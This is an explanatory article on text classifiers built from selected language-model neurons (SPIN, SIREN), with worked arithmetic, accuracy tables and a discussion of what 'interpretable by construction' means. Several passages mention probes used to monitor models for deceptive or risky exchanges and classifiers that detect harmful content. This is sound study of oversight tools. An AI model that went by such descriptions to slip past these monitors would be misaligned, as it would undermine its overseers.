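# Classifiers built from selected neurons, and what makes a classifier interpretable by construction

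## Neurons, probes and linear classifiers

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Many classifiers are built on a language model, a large neural network that has learned to predict words from a great deal of text. Researchers usually do this by training a small classifier on the numbers from the network's last layer. The less common method covered here uses numbers from inside the network. Researchers select a small share of its internal values, known as neurons, join them into one list and train a weighted sum on that list. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) built classifiers of this kind in *SPIN* and credited them with "intrinsic" interpretability, meaning that they need no separate explanation method. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know what a neuron is, how a text becomes a list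 of numbers, and how a weighted sum uses that list.

### From a review to a list of numbers

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The review "The plot drags, but I loved it." has nine tokens if every word stays whole. The model then looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token in a table learned during training, and adds information about the token's position. In the original transformer of 2017, the design that became standard for language models, each vector had 512 numbers.

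The nine vectors pass through a stack of layers, typically between 12 and 96 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Transformers*). Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and is the only step that moves information between tokens. A left-to-right model such as GPT-2 can use only earlier tokens here, while a model such as BERT uses tokens on both sides. The feed-forward step then works on each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so each token's vector is a running sum. The vector a layer outputs for a token is that token's hidden state. After a few layers, the hidden state at "loved" can carry information about "plot drags" and "but" as well as about the word itself.

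The feed-forward step has an interior of its own. In the original transformer it computes

FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where x is the token's vector and the W's and b's are numbers fixed in training. Multiplying by W₁ stretches the 512 numbers to 2,048. ReLU, the nonlinearity, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone. The 2,048 numbers at this point are the feed-forward activations. W₂ then shrinks them back to 512 so that the result fits the running sum. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, spells out a useful way to see this last step: every activation has its own row in W₂, and the block's output is each activation times its row, all added up. A high activation therefore adds a lot of one particular vector to the hidden state, and an activation of zero adds nothing.

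Recent open models such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama use a gated version, for which *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives the formula

MLP(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Each activation is now a product of two parts and can be negative. In Gemma 3 4B, the same study found that the typical neuron's values are sharply concentrated at zero, with long tails on both sides. This changes how to read a classifier's weights, because a gated neuron with a positive weight can lower the score, while a ReLU neuron with the same weight can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

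*Induction Meets Biology* uses the word "neuron" only for a feed-forward activation. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses it for a single dimension of any component's output, so one layer of BERT-base has 768 hidden-state neurons. Here, a neuron means one coordinate of an internal vector, either a hidden state or a list of feed-forward activations. This broader sense is more convenient because Jiao and colleagues tried both kinds.

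The two kinds are not equivalent, though, because the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately. Mixing the coordinates before that step changes what the network computes. No such operation applies to the block's output, which goes into the hidden state. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest sets of coordinates that could reproduce how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects. The sets were about 100 times smaller when they used activations than when they used the block's outputs, and they suspect that this difference in how the nonlinearity applies is the reason.

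A twelve-layer model with the widths above produces 6,144 hidden-state coordinates and 24,576 feed-forward activations for every token. Reviews differ in length, so the total number of values varies, but a weighted sum needs a list of fixed length. Pooling turns the vectors of all tokens into one vector for the text. The table shows invented values of two neurons, A and B, on the nine tokens, with the results of two ways of pooling.

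| | The | plot | drags | , | but | I | loved | it | . | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

Another option is to keep only one token's values. For left-to-right models, people usually take the last token, the only one whose values can reflect the whole text. For BERT, they usually take a special marker at the front. On the review above, taking the last token would make A and B look identical, at 0.3 each. Jiao and colleagues tuned the choice of pooling method. Across their 24 combinations of pretrained model and dataset, the mean worked best in 20 and the maximum in the other four, and feed-forward activations beat hidden states in 22. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language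 Models* (2026), which is about monitoring a model's answers, also averages over tokens as standard practice. All pooling loses information. A mean of 0.5 for neuron A could come from one strong activation on "loved" or from nine weak ones, and the classifier can't distinguish between them.

### Logistic regression

The rule that turns the pooled list into a label is usually logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias. The result is the logit:

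z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The logit can be any number, positive or negative. To turn it into a probability, the rule applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. (The literature also uses σ for the nonlinearity in the gated formula, which is a different function.) A logit of 0 gives a probability of one half, so the rule predicts "positive" whenever the logit is above 0.

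Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, classify a film review using six hand-designed inputs. These include the number of positive words (3, weight 2.5), the number of negative words (2, weight −5.0) and whether the word "no" occurs (it does, weight −1.2). With the other three inputs and the bias, the logit is 0.833 and the probability of a positive review is 0.70. Each input's contribution is easy to see. The two negative words subtract 10 from the logit, the three positive words add 7.5, and the remaining terms together bring it above zero.

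Now put neurons in place of the word counts. Let neuron A have a weight of 3.0 and neuron B a weight of −1.5, with a bias of 0.2, and use the mean values from the table:

z = 3.0 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.5

The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, so the classifier labels the review positive, without much confidence. Neuron A contributes +1.5 to the logit and neuron B contributes −1.2, both measured against a baseline of zero. If B had been zero throughout, the logit would have been 1.7 and the probability 0.85. The idea that A tracks the praise and B the complaint comes from the words above the columns in the table; the arithmetic doesn't establish it.

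Training on labelled examples adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the true labels. For one example, the slope of the standard loss with respect to weight wⱼ is (σ(z) − y)xⱼ, where y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. Our review is positive, so the error, σ(z) − y, is 0.62 − 1 = −0.38. A step of size 0.1 against the slope moves A's weight from 3.0 to about 3.02 and B's from −1.5 to about −1.47. Both changes raise the logit, and B's weight moves further because B had the larger value. The problem is convex, so this downhill search cannot get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest.

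With tens of thousands of neurons to choose from, some will correlate with the training labels by chance, and the procedure will give them weight. The standard remedy is to add a penalty on large weights to the loss. An L2 penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In both, λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The two formulas look alike, but the L1 penalty reduces a list of thousands of inputs to a short one, while the L2 penalty keeps nearly all of them. With λ = 0.1, the L2 penalty pulls a weight of 2 towards zero with a force of 0.4 (the slope 2λw), but a weight of 0.01 with a force of only 0.002. Small weights therefore shrink but rarely reach zero. The L1 penalty pulls with a force of 0.1 at either size. If moving a neuron's weight away from zero would lower the loss by less than 0.1 per unit of weight,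 the weight ends up at exactly zero and the neuron drops out of the classifier.

L1 and L2 penalties also differ in how they handle duplicate neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, and the rule needs a combined weight of 2 on them. Under L2, splitting the weight evenly gives a penalty of 2λ and putting it all on one neuron gives 4λ, so both neurons are kept. Under L1, the penalty is 2λ either way, and which neuron gets a nonzero weight can depend on details of the software. Sajjad and colleagues report the same pattern in studies that rank neurons by weight. L1 selects a few specialised neurons, L2 selects groups that work together, and a mixture called elastic net is meant to find both. The choice of penalty therefore partly determines which neurons are listed as "important".

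### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier whose inputs are the internal activations of a model with frozen weights. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the basic procedure, which is to pick a layer, record its activations for each input, and train a linear classifier on them to predict some property of the input.

The term "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. They used probes to measure how well a linear rule could separate the classes at each depth of an image network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of validation images wrong. A probe after the first block of layers got 94% wrong, and one after the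 last block 31%, with an almost unbroken fall in between. The information about the image becomes easier for a linear rule to use, but its amount doesn't increase, because each layer computes its values from the layer below. Some of this improvement can occur without training the network. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% at higher layers.

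Language researchers were using probes slightly before the name was adopted. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Work on translation networks followed in 2016. These networks had no explicit component for grammar, and researchers wanted to find out how much grammatical information their internal vectors held anyway. There is a long debate about what a successful probe fails to show about the network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes, first used for diagnosis, more recently came to be used for live monitoring as well, where they flag risky or deceptive exchanges with less computation than a second language model would need.

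To build a classifier from selected neurons, researchers use probes to choose the neurons and then train another linear model on them. This model has the same mathematical form as a probe, but its output is used as the label rather than only as a measurement.

### The rule and the network behind it

To understand a classifier whose last step is a short weighted sum of neurons, a person must understand both the network that computes the pooled neuron values from the text and the rule that turns those values into a label. The rule is easy to check. For the review above, it is 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.2. But it doesn't explain why neuron A had a value of 0.5. The textbook example hides this gap because its inputs were already things like "number of negative words". Jurafsky and Martin note that looking at the role of each input helps to explain a decision because the inputs to logistic regression are often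 designed by people, but nobody designed neuron A. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, goes further and denies that linear models are interpretable merely because they are linear, since readers can't follow a long enough sum, and a sum of anonymous inputs has parts that mean nothing to them. Jiao and colleagues kept their final step linear partly for interpretability, which makes the rule easier to read but doesn't change how hard the network is to understand.

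## How a classifier is built from selected neurons

SPIN is the clearest example of a neuron-selection classifier. It trains one probe per layer to choose neurons, then trains a single classifier on the chosen ones. Jiao and colleagues published the final version in the Findings of the ACL in August 2024. SPIN doesn't change the language model. It runs the model on each text, stores the model's internal values, and does everything else with those stored values.

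### SPIN step by step

For each text, every layer produces a table with one row per token and one column per neuron. SPIN uses either hidden-state coordinates or feed-forward activations as the neurons, one kind at a time. Pooling reduces the table to a single row, p.

Each layer then gets its own probe, a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. For one layer and N training texts, training solves

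minimise (1/N) Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, σ(w · pᵢ + b)) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where pᵢ is the pooled row for text i, yᵢ is its label and σ is the sigmoid. A 48-layer model needs 48 of these probes. SPIN has no use for their predictions, only for their weights. It turns each weight into a share of the layer's total, ignoring the sign:

sⱼ = |wⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖ|

The procedure sorts the neurons by share, from largest to smallest, and keeps them in that order until their running total reaches a threshold η. This gives the smallest set of neurons whose shares add up to at least η. The procedure assumes that a neuron with a large weight is important.

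Suppose a layer has five neurons with nonzero weights. The absolute weights add up to 10, so the shares are easy to work out.

| Neuron | Weight | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

With η = 0.4, the first neuron is enough to meet the threshold, so the layer contributes one neuron. It contributes two with η = 0.8 and three with η = 0.9. With η = 1.0, it contributes all five neurons that the L1 penalty left with nonzero weights.

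η is a share of weight, so the number of neurons it selects can vary a lot between layers. If a layer had 100 neurons with equal weights, η = 0.4 would keep 40 of them, but if the probe put most of its weight on one neuron, it might keep only that one. The selection rule doesn't use the probe's accuracy, so a layer that predicts the label badly can supply more neurons than one that predicts it well.

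The last step joins the kept values from all layers into one list, x, and trains a new logistic regression on it:

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, σ(W · xᵢ + b))

This formula has no penalty term, and its weights are learned from scratch. Neuron 1 had a weight of 5 in its own layer's probe, but that weight was used only to select the neuron. Its weight in the final rule could be much smaller, or even negative, because neurons from other layers now carry some of the same information.

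### Choosing the settings

The user has to choose the kind of neuron, the pooling method, λ and η. Jiao and colleagues searched a grid of two kinds of neuron, four pooling methods, five values of λ and twelve of η, or 480 combinations for each model and dataset.

The reported values of λ are probably the inverse setting found in common software, usually called C, where a larger value means a weaker penalty. If so, anyone rebuilding SPIN from the formula alone would get the strength of the penalty backwards. The grid goes up to 10, and several of the best settings use 5 or 10. With λ = 10 in the formula above and two equally common labels, no neuron can get a nonzero weight unless some neuron's average value differs between the labels by more than 4λ, which is 40. Averaged activations rarely differ by close to that much.

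The best threshold η ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across the 24 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of 0.6. For DistilBERT, a small six-layer model, the best value on both sets of film reviews was 1.0, at which the threshold drops nothing. Larger models generally did best with lower thresholds.

### Accuracy

The main baseline is a classifier trained on the last layer's hidden states. The table gives accuracy on IMDb, a set of 50,000 film reviews, for five of the eight models, along with the η that worked best.

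| Model | Last layer only | SPIN | Best η |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 86.95% | 89.78% | 1.0 |
| RoBERTa | 89.67% | 93.61% | 0.5 |
| GPT2 | 87.72% | 91.94% | 0.6 |
| GPT2-XL | 91.86% | 94.92% | 0.4 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 90.50% | 96.12% | 0.3 |

With GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, SPIN misclassified about 508 of every 10,000 reviews, compared with 814 using the last layer alone. SPIN beat the baseline in all 24 combinations. The largest gain was on EDOS, a set of online posts that people had labelled as sexist or not, where Flan-T5-S's macro F1 score rose from 59.62 to 74.51. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found, and macro F1 averages it over the labels.) Jiao and colleagues call this rise a 25% improvement because they divide the gain by the baseline score. The gain was smaller on larger models. For example, LLaMA2-13B went from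 94.55% to 96.06% on IMDb.

These models are old now, and the results matter mainly as a test of the method. Even at the time, fine-tuning, which means training the whole language model further on the task, usually worked better than using SPIN on the frozen model. A fine-tuned DistilBERT with an ordinary classifier on top reached 92.80% on IMDb, three points more than SPIN on the frozen version. Fine-tuned RoBERTa and GPT2 also did better than SPIN on their frozen versions. Adding SPIN to the fine-tuned models raised accuracy by 0.08 points for DistilBERT, 0.44 for GPT2 and 1.01 for RoBERTa. SPIN's main advantage was that it needs little compute, since it trains only small linear classifiers.

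It's also unclear where the gain over the last layer comes from. For GPT models, the baseline used only the last token, while most of the best SPIN settings averaged over all tokens. SPIN also used activations instead of hidden states in most cases, and its settings were chosen from a grid. A comparison on GPT2-XL helps separate the effect of joining layers from these other differences. It compares selected neurons from a single layer with selected neurons joined across layers, when only the first 8, 16, 24, 32 or 48 layers are available.

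| Layers available | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons from one layer | 87.17% | 89.84% | 92.72% | 94.12% | 92.41% |
| Neurons joined across layers | 88.34% | 92.09% | 94.70% | 94.91% | 94.92% |

One layer's neurons reach 94.12%, which is already 2.26 points above the baseline. Joining the layers adds another 0.80. About three quarters of the total gain is therefore available from one well-chosen layer. (Jiao and colleagues describe the first row as the best single layer in each range. That can't be right for the last column, because the first 48 layers include the first 32.)

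The second row also shows why SPIN can save time when it is used. If the list contains only neurons from the first 24 layers, the computer can stop there and skip the other 24. This is called early exit, and on GPT2-XL it lowers the score by 0.22 points. Jiao and colleagues claim up to 99% of full performance from 60% of the layers. GPT2-XL does slightly better than that, but DistilBERT falls from 89.78% to 87.45%. Each exit point also needs its own final classifier because the inputs differ.

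### Selected neurons against random ones

Selecting neurons is useful only if the selected neurons classify better than random ones. Jiao and colleagues tested this on GPT2-XL and IMDb by taking a fixed number of neurons from each layer, either the top-ranked or random ones. The second column of the table gives the total number of neurons, which is the number per layer multiplied by the model's 48 layers.

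| Neurons per layer | Total | Selected | Random | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 93.71% | 69.90% | 23.81 |
| 5 | 240 | 94.24% | 74.78% | 19.46 |
| 10 | 480 | 94.42% | 82.75% | 11.67 |
| 50 | 2,400 | 94.47% | 87.01% | 7.46 |
| 100 | 4,800 | 94.63% | 90.98% | 3.65 |

The ranking finds useful neurons. The 48 selected neurons beat both 4,800 random ones and the baseline, which uses all 1,600 values of the last hidden state. But random neurons are informative too, since 48 of them get almost 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and 4,800 of them close most of the gap with the selected neurons. Information about whether a review is positive is therefore spread widely through the network, and the selected neurons capture it unusually efficiently.

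The same thing happens with a very different label, grammaticality. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell grammatical sentences from ones they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They first joined the hidden states of all layers, then fitted a single L1 probe and adjusted the penalty to get the share of nonzero weights they wanted. Then they trained a new L2 classifier on the neurons with nonzero weights. On a standard test of grammar, it still worked well with 0.01% of the neurons, or about ten. Random sets of the same size, averaged over 30 draws, also did better than chance, and the gap between selected and random neurons widened as the sets got smaller.

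### From percentages to counts

Jiao and colleagues mostly give the size of the selection as a percentage. At η = 0.4, SPIN keeps about 3% of the neurons in each layer, and even at 0.8 it keeps less than a quarter. In GPT2-XL, which has 6,400 feed-forward activations in each of its 48 layers, even 3% is roughly 190 neurons per layer, so the final rule has about 9,000 inputs. A quarter would be 1,600 neurons per layer, or 76,800 in total.

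The classifier that scored 94.92% on IMDb used η = 0.4 and adds up about 9,000 products for every review. The version with one neuron per layer adds up 48 and scores 93.71%, so using almost 200 times as many neurons raised accuracy by 1.2 points. The larger classifier is the better choice for someone who only wants the label, because 9,000 multiplications take negligible compute compared with running the language model. But someone who wants to read the rule would have to follow about 9,000 terms instead of 48.

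### SIREN and the change of final rule

In *LLM Safety From Within* (April 2026), Jiao, Liu and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, applied the same approach to detecting harmful content. Their system, SIREN, is an alternative to guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to read a prompt or a response and write a verdict such as "unsafe". SIREN instead uses the internal values of an ordinary language model.

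The first half is SPIN again, with averaging as the only pooling method. Each layer gets an L1 probe, and η decides how many of its neurons to keep. The first change comes when SIREN joins the layers. It multiplies the kept values from layer l by a weight that depends on how well that layer's probe did on validation data:

αₗ = (fₗ − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

Here fₗ is the F1 score of the layer's probe, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest scores of any layer. If three layers scored 70, 76 and 79, their weights would be 0, 0.67 and 1. The worst layer always gets a weight of zero, which removes all its neurons, however many were kept under η. This partly fixes a weakness in SPIN's selection, where a poor layer could contribute too many neurons.

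The layer weights raised average F1 by 1.3 points on both models where the team tested them, from 84.3 to 85.6 on Qwen3-0.6B and from 84.4 to 85.7 on Llama3.2-1B. This is a little surprising, because a classifier could undo the scaling by learning a larger weight for any input that had been made smaller, except where the layer weight is zero. The scaling presumably helps because training stops early and large inputs have more influence at the start. Jiao and colleagues describe αₗ as a prior on which layers matter, and leave the final weighting to the classifier.

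The paper also gives exact counts for Llama3.2-1B. Of 32,706 neurons, η = 0.6 keeps 571 (1.75%) and η = 0.9 keeps 4,214 (12.9%). The total is close to 16 layers of 2,048 values each, so the neurons are probably hidden-state coordinates. Average F1 was 84.0 with the smaller set, 85.8 with the larger one, and 85.7 with every neuron that had a nonzero weight. An appendix gives the share kept as 10 to 50% per layer for the same range of η, which doesn't fit these counts.

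The second change is to the final rule, where SIREN replaces SPIN's weighted sum with a multilayer perceptron. This small neural network computes many weighted sums of its inputs, passes each through a nonlinearity, and repeats the process before producing a score. SIREN's network has two or three of these repeated steps, called hidden layers, with 64 to 2,048 units in each.

In a weighted sum, each neuron has a fixed effect on the logit. If neuron A has a weight of 3, raising A by 0.2 adds 0.6, whatever the other neurons are doing. In a perceptron with a hidden layer, A's effect can depend on other neurons, so a reader can't look it up in a list of weights. Suppose the perceptron has one hidden unit, ReLU(A − B), whose value it multiplies by 2 to get the logit. If A is 0.5 and B is 0.8, the unit's value is zero, and raising A by 0.2 changes nothing. If B is 0.1 instead, the same rise in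 A adds 0.4 to the logit.

Jiao and colleagues explain their choice of a perceptron with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept along a direction in its internal values. They take this to justify linear probes within one layer, but write that features joined from several layers "need not follow this linearity". A perceptron can also handle duplicated or correlated neurons and learn how signals from different layers combine. In the earlier SPIN paper of 2024, they conceded that a more sophisticated final classifier could be more accurate, but kept the linear one to match earlier work and "ensure interpretability".

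It is unclear how much accuracy the perceptron adds. On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probe reached an F1 of about 79, and SIREN scored around eight points higher. The probe is linear and uses one layer, while SIREN is nonlinear and uses all of them, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the perceptron from that of the extra layers. The ablations, which change one part of the system at a time, cover η, the layer weights and the probes' penalty, but none tests a linear rule on the same selected neurons.

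On Qwen3-4B, SIREN's average F1 over seven benchmarks was 86.7, compared with 83.4 for Qwen3Guard-4B, a guard model built on the same language model. SIREN trains about 14 million parameters, roughly 250 times fewer than the guard model. More than half of its lead comes from one benchmark, OpenAI Moderation, where it scored 91.2 against 78.3, and the guard model scored higher on two of the other six. SIREN also had the advantage of training on the training portions of all seven benchmarks, while the guard models were tested as released. Think, a set of reasoning traces that SIREN had not trained on, is a fairer test. SIREN beat the guard models there too, by an average of 11.2% in F1 for the 8B models.

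### Other ways of choosing, and not choosing

SPIN's threshold descends directly from one that Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) used in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* to find neurons in translation networks and language models that held information about grammar, such as whether a word is a verb. They trained a linear classifier with an elastic-net penalty, sorted its weights by absolute value, and took the top neurons up to some percentage of the total weight. They also retrained the classifier on those neurons alone. This procedure has all the main parts of SPIN's selection, but they used it to study the network and had no plan to use the classifier itself.

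Two years later, some of the same researchers used neuron selection to save computation. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) joined BERT's 13 layers (counting the input embeddings as a layer), for a total of 9,984 neurons, and looked for the smallest set that kept at least 97% of full performance. They needed 30 neurons for short film reviews, 10 to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, and 320 to decide whether one sentence followed from another on the hardest dataset. But they had first fine-tuned BERT for these tasks, which reshapes its internal values around the label, so needing only 30 neurons is a much smaller achievement than it would be with a frozen model.

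They also removed duplicate neurons, which SPIN does not do explicitly. They grouped neurons whose values rose and fell together and kept one at random from each group. In BERT this removed 85% of the neurons with no loss of average accuracy. Almost all the groups lay within one layer or between neighbouring layers. SPIN's L1 penalty discourages duplicates within a layer, but each layer has its own probe, so SPIN can still select two near-copies from adjacent layers.

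A classifier can be as small as one neuron. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) looked for single feed-forward neurons in RoBERTa that could do a task alone. Their rule predicts one label if the neuron's value is above its average on the training data, and the other label otherwise. On IMDb, the best neuron was right 92.0% of the time. The full model got 91.6% with prompt tuning, which leaves the model frozen and trains a few artificial tokens to put in front of the text. On tweets, though, the single-neuron approach got only 56.0%, against 70.0% for prompt tuning.

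The IMDb result depends on those artificial tokens, which were trained for the task. The researchers took the neuron's value at one of them. When they instead used the average or maximum over the words of the review, as SPIN does, they found hardly any neurons that predicted well. The rule is very simple, but its accuracy depends partly on a trained prompt that nobody can read.

Several more recent studies run a single L1 probe over all layers at once, so that it selects among neurons from every layer. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) used this method to separate human writing from the output of six language models. They repeated the selection 15 times for each language model and kept only neurons that appeared in at least 12 runs. That left 45 to 62 of BERT's 9,216 hidden-state neurons. Classifiers using only these were 86.5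 to 97.2% accurate, depending on the language model, compared with 90.5 to 98.8% for classifiers using all 9,216.

Competition between layers affected where the chosen neurons came from. For the four models trained to follow instructions, 30 to 36% of the chosen neurons were in BERT's last layer, compared with 3.8% and 13.3% for the other two. SPIN could not produce this pattern as easily, because it takes the same share of weight from every layer. Blicharz and Grunwald also tested whether a selection works on new sources of text. They chose 91 to 125 neurons using some families of language models and tested them on a family they had left out. Accuracy was 76.3 to 93.7%, compared with 88.6 to 99.7% with all neurons. Using only the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 points, more than it usually did on familiar sources.

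Neurons can be selected using other criteria alongside the classifier's accuracy. *H-Neurons* (2025) describes a search for neurons that predict when a language model's answer is a hallucination, meaning a false statement that the model presents as fact. The researchers choose the penalty strength of an L1 classifier to maximise the sum of two scores, the classifier's accuracy and how well the language model still answers trivia questions after they suppress the selected neurons. The second score is lower when the selection includes neurons the model needs for other things.

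A classifier can also be built without selecting neurons. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) took all 4,096 values of LLaMA-3.1-8B's last hidden state at the last token and trained a six-layer perceptron with 12.6 million parameters to detect harmful prompts and responses. Its F1 was 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on Aegis 2.0, two of the benchmarks that SIREN used. SIREN scored 83.8 and 82.9 with the same language model. The two teams prepared the data differently and may not have computed F1 in the same way, so these scores don't establish which is better. They suggest that when the final rule is a large perceptron, choosing neurons from every layer may not improve much on using the whole last layer.

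Khatri and colleagues conclude that safety information in the hidden states is linearly separable, meaning a weighted sum could pick it out. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they report results only for the perceptron.

### The interpretability claims

Jiao and colleagues make two claims about SPIN. The first is that it has "intrinsic" interpretability. They argue that training the linear probes and selecting neurons by weight are both interpretable in themselves, and that joining the neurons leaves the knowledge in each one "unchanged before being fed into the classification head". They illustrate this with plots of GPT2-XL, where the scores of positive and negative reviews move further apart as the classifier includes neurons from more layers.

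The second claim is "post-hoc" interpretability, meaning explanations produced after training. Leaving out the pooling step and applying the finished classifier to each token's values gives a separate prediction for every word. The SPIN paper also states that neither full fine-tuning nor its variants that need less computation offer comparable interpretability.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues had earlier used nearly the same selection procedure. They called their goal "post-hoc" decomposability, a term they took from Lipton, because they were analysing the neurons of a network that had already been trained. SPIN also selects neurons from a trained network, but it uses the resulting linear rule to make the predictions, and the SPIN paper applies the word "intrinsic" to that whole classifier.

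## What interpretable by construction means

Jiao and colleagues call SPIN's interpretability "intrinsic" without defining the word. Other researchers also write "inherently interpretable" or "interpretable by construction". These terms usually mean that the model's form lets a person understand its decisions. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such models, describes the explanation as "inseparable from the computation itself".

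"Interpretable by construction" excludes classifiers that need a separate program to explain their decisions afterwards, but it doesn't specify how much a person has to understand, or which person. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) treats the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) calls current research on interpretable AI "ill-posed" and proposes testing whether the user can correctly predict the model's outputs.

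### Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

Much of the vocabulary comes from Lipton, who complained in 2016 that researchers called models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton split transparency into three properties and asked researchers to specify which one they mean when they claim a model is interpretable.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude. For example, people may disagree about whether a sum of 50 terms takes too long to work through, but nobody could work through one of 50 million.

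A large model can make each prediction in only a few steps. A decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, can have a million end points and still classify each case with 20 questions. A weighted sum has no such shortcut, because every nonzero input affects every decision.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, one step in a medical decision tree might check whether the patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs are not decomposable. Lipton also warns against taking the meaning of a weight for granted. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

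Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks. A linear rule satisfies this property more easily than the other properties, but algorithmic transparency does little to explain why a particular review got its label.

A linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network on the first two properties, so Lipton doesn't count linear models as interpretable in themselves. Lipton also notes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match deep networks, in which case they keep their algorithmic transparency but lose decomposability. A neuron-selection classifier is an extreme case because a deep network produces all its inputs.

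These properties are still in use. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) adopted all three in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a large survey, and added that explainability depends on the audience. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) used them in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* to sort 16 interpretable methods, then tested the methods on 216 datasets. They classed decision trees as simulatable and logistic regression as decomposable. That's reasonable for their data, which came in tables whose columns usually stand for something like age or price, but the classification doesn't carry over to a logistic regression on neurons.

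### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for building interpretable models is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A black box here is a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or a trade secret. Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should avoid black boxes wherever they can, and should not rely on a second model to explain the first. Interpretable models "provide their own explanations", which match what the models compute.

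One objection to explaining a black box with a second model is that if the second model matched every prediction, nobody would need the black box. If it matches 90% of them, its explanations are wrong for the other 10%. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the two models use the same information. Suppose a black box predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. The second model could reproduce those predictions using race, and the explanation given to a defendant would then wrongly name race as the reason.

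Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information per person, so a 1% rate of typing errors would put at least one error in more than half of all forms. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin also gives a scoring system with five items. For example, it adds a point for two or more prior arrests and subtracts one for being 40 or older at release. The total runs from −1, which means an 11.9% risk of arrest within three years, to 4, which means a 95.3% risk.

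Rudin argues that a readable model can be as accurate as a black box, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, though many people assume otherwise. In a 2018 competition on predicting credit default, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead submitted an interpretable model, which did as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

Rudin thinks interpretability can't have a general definition, because what people need differs between fields. An interpretable model usually has a constrained form. For structured data, a useful constraint is to keep the number of terms small, since people can handle only about seven things at once.

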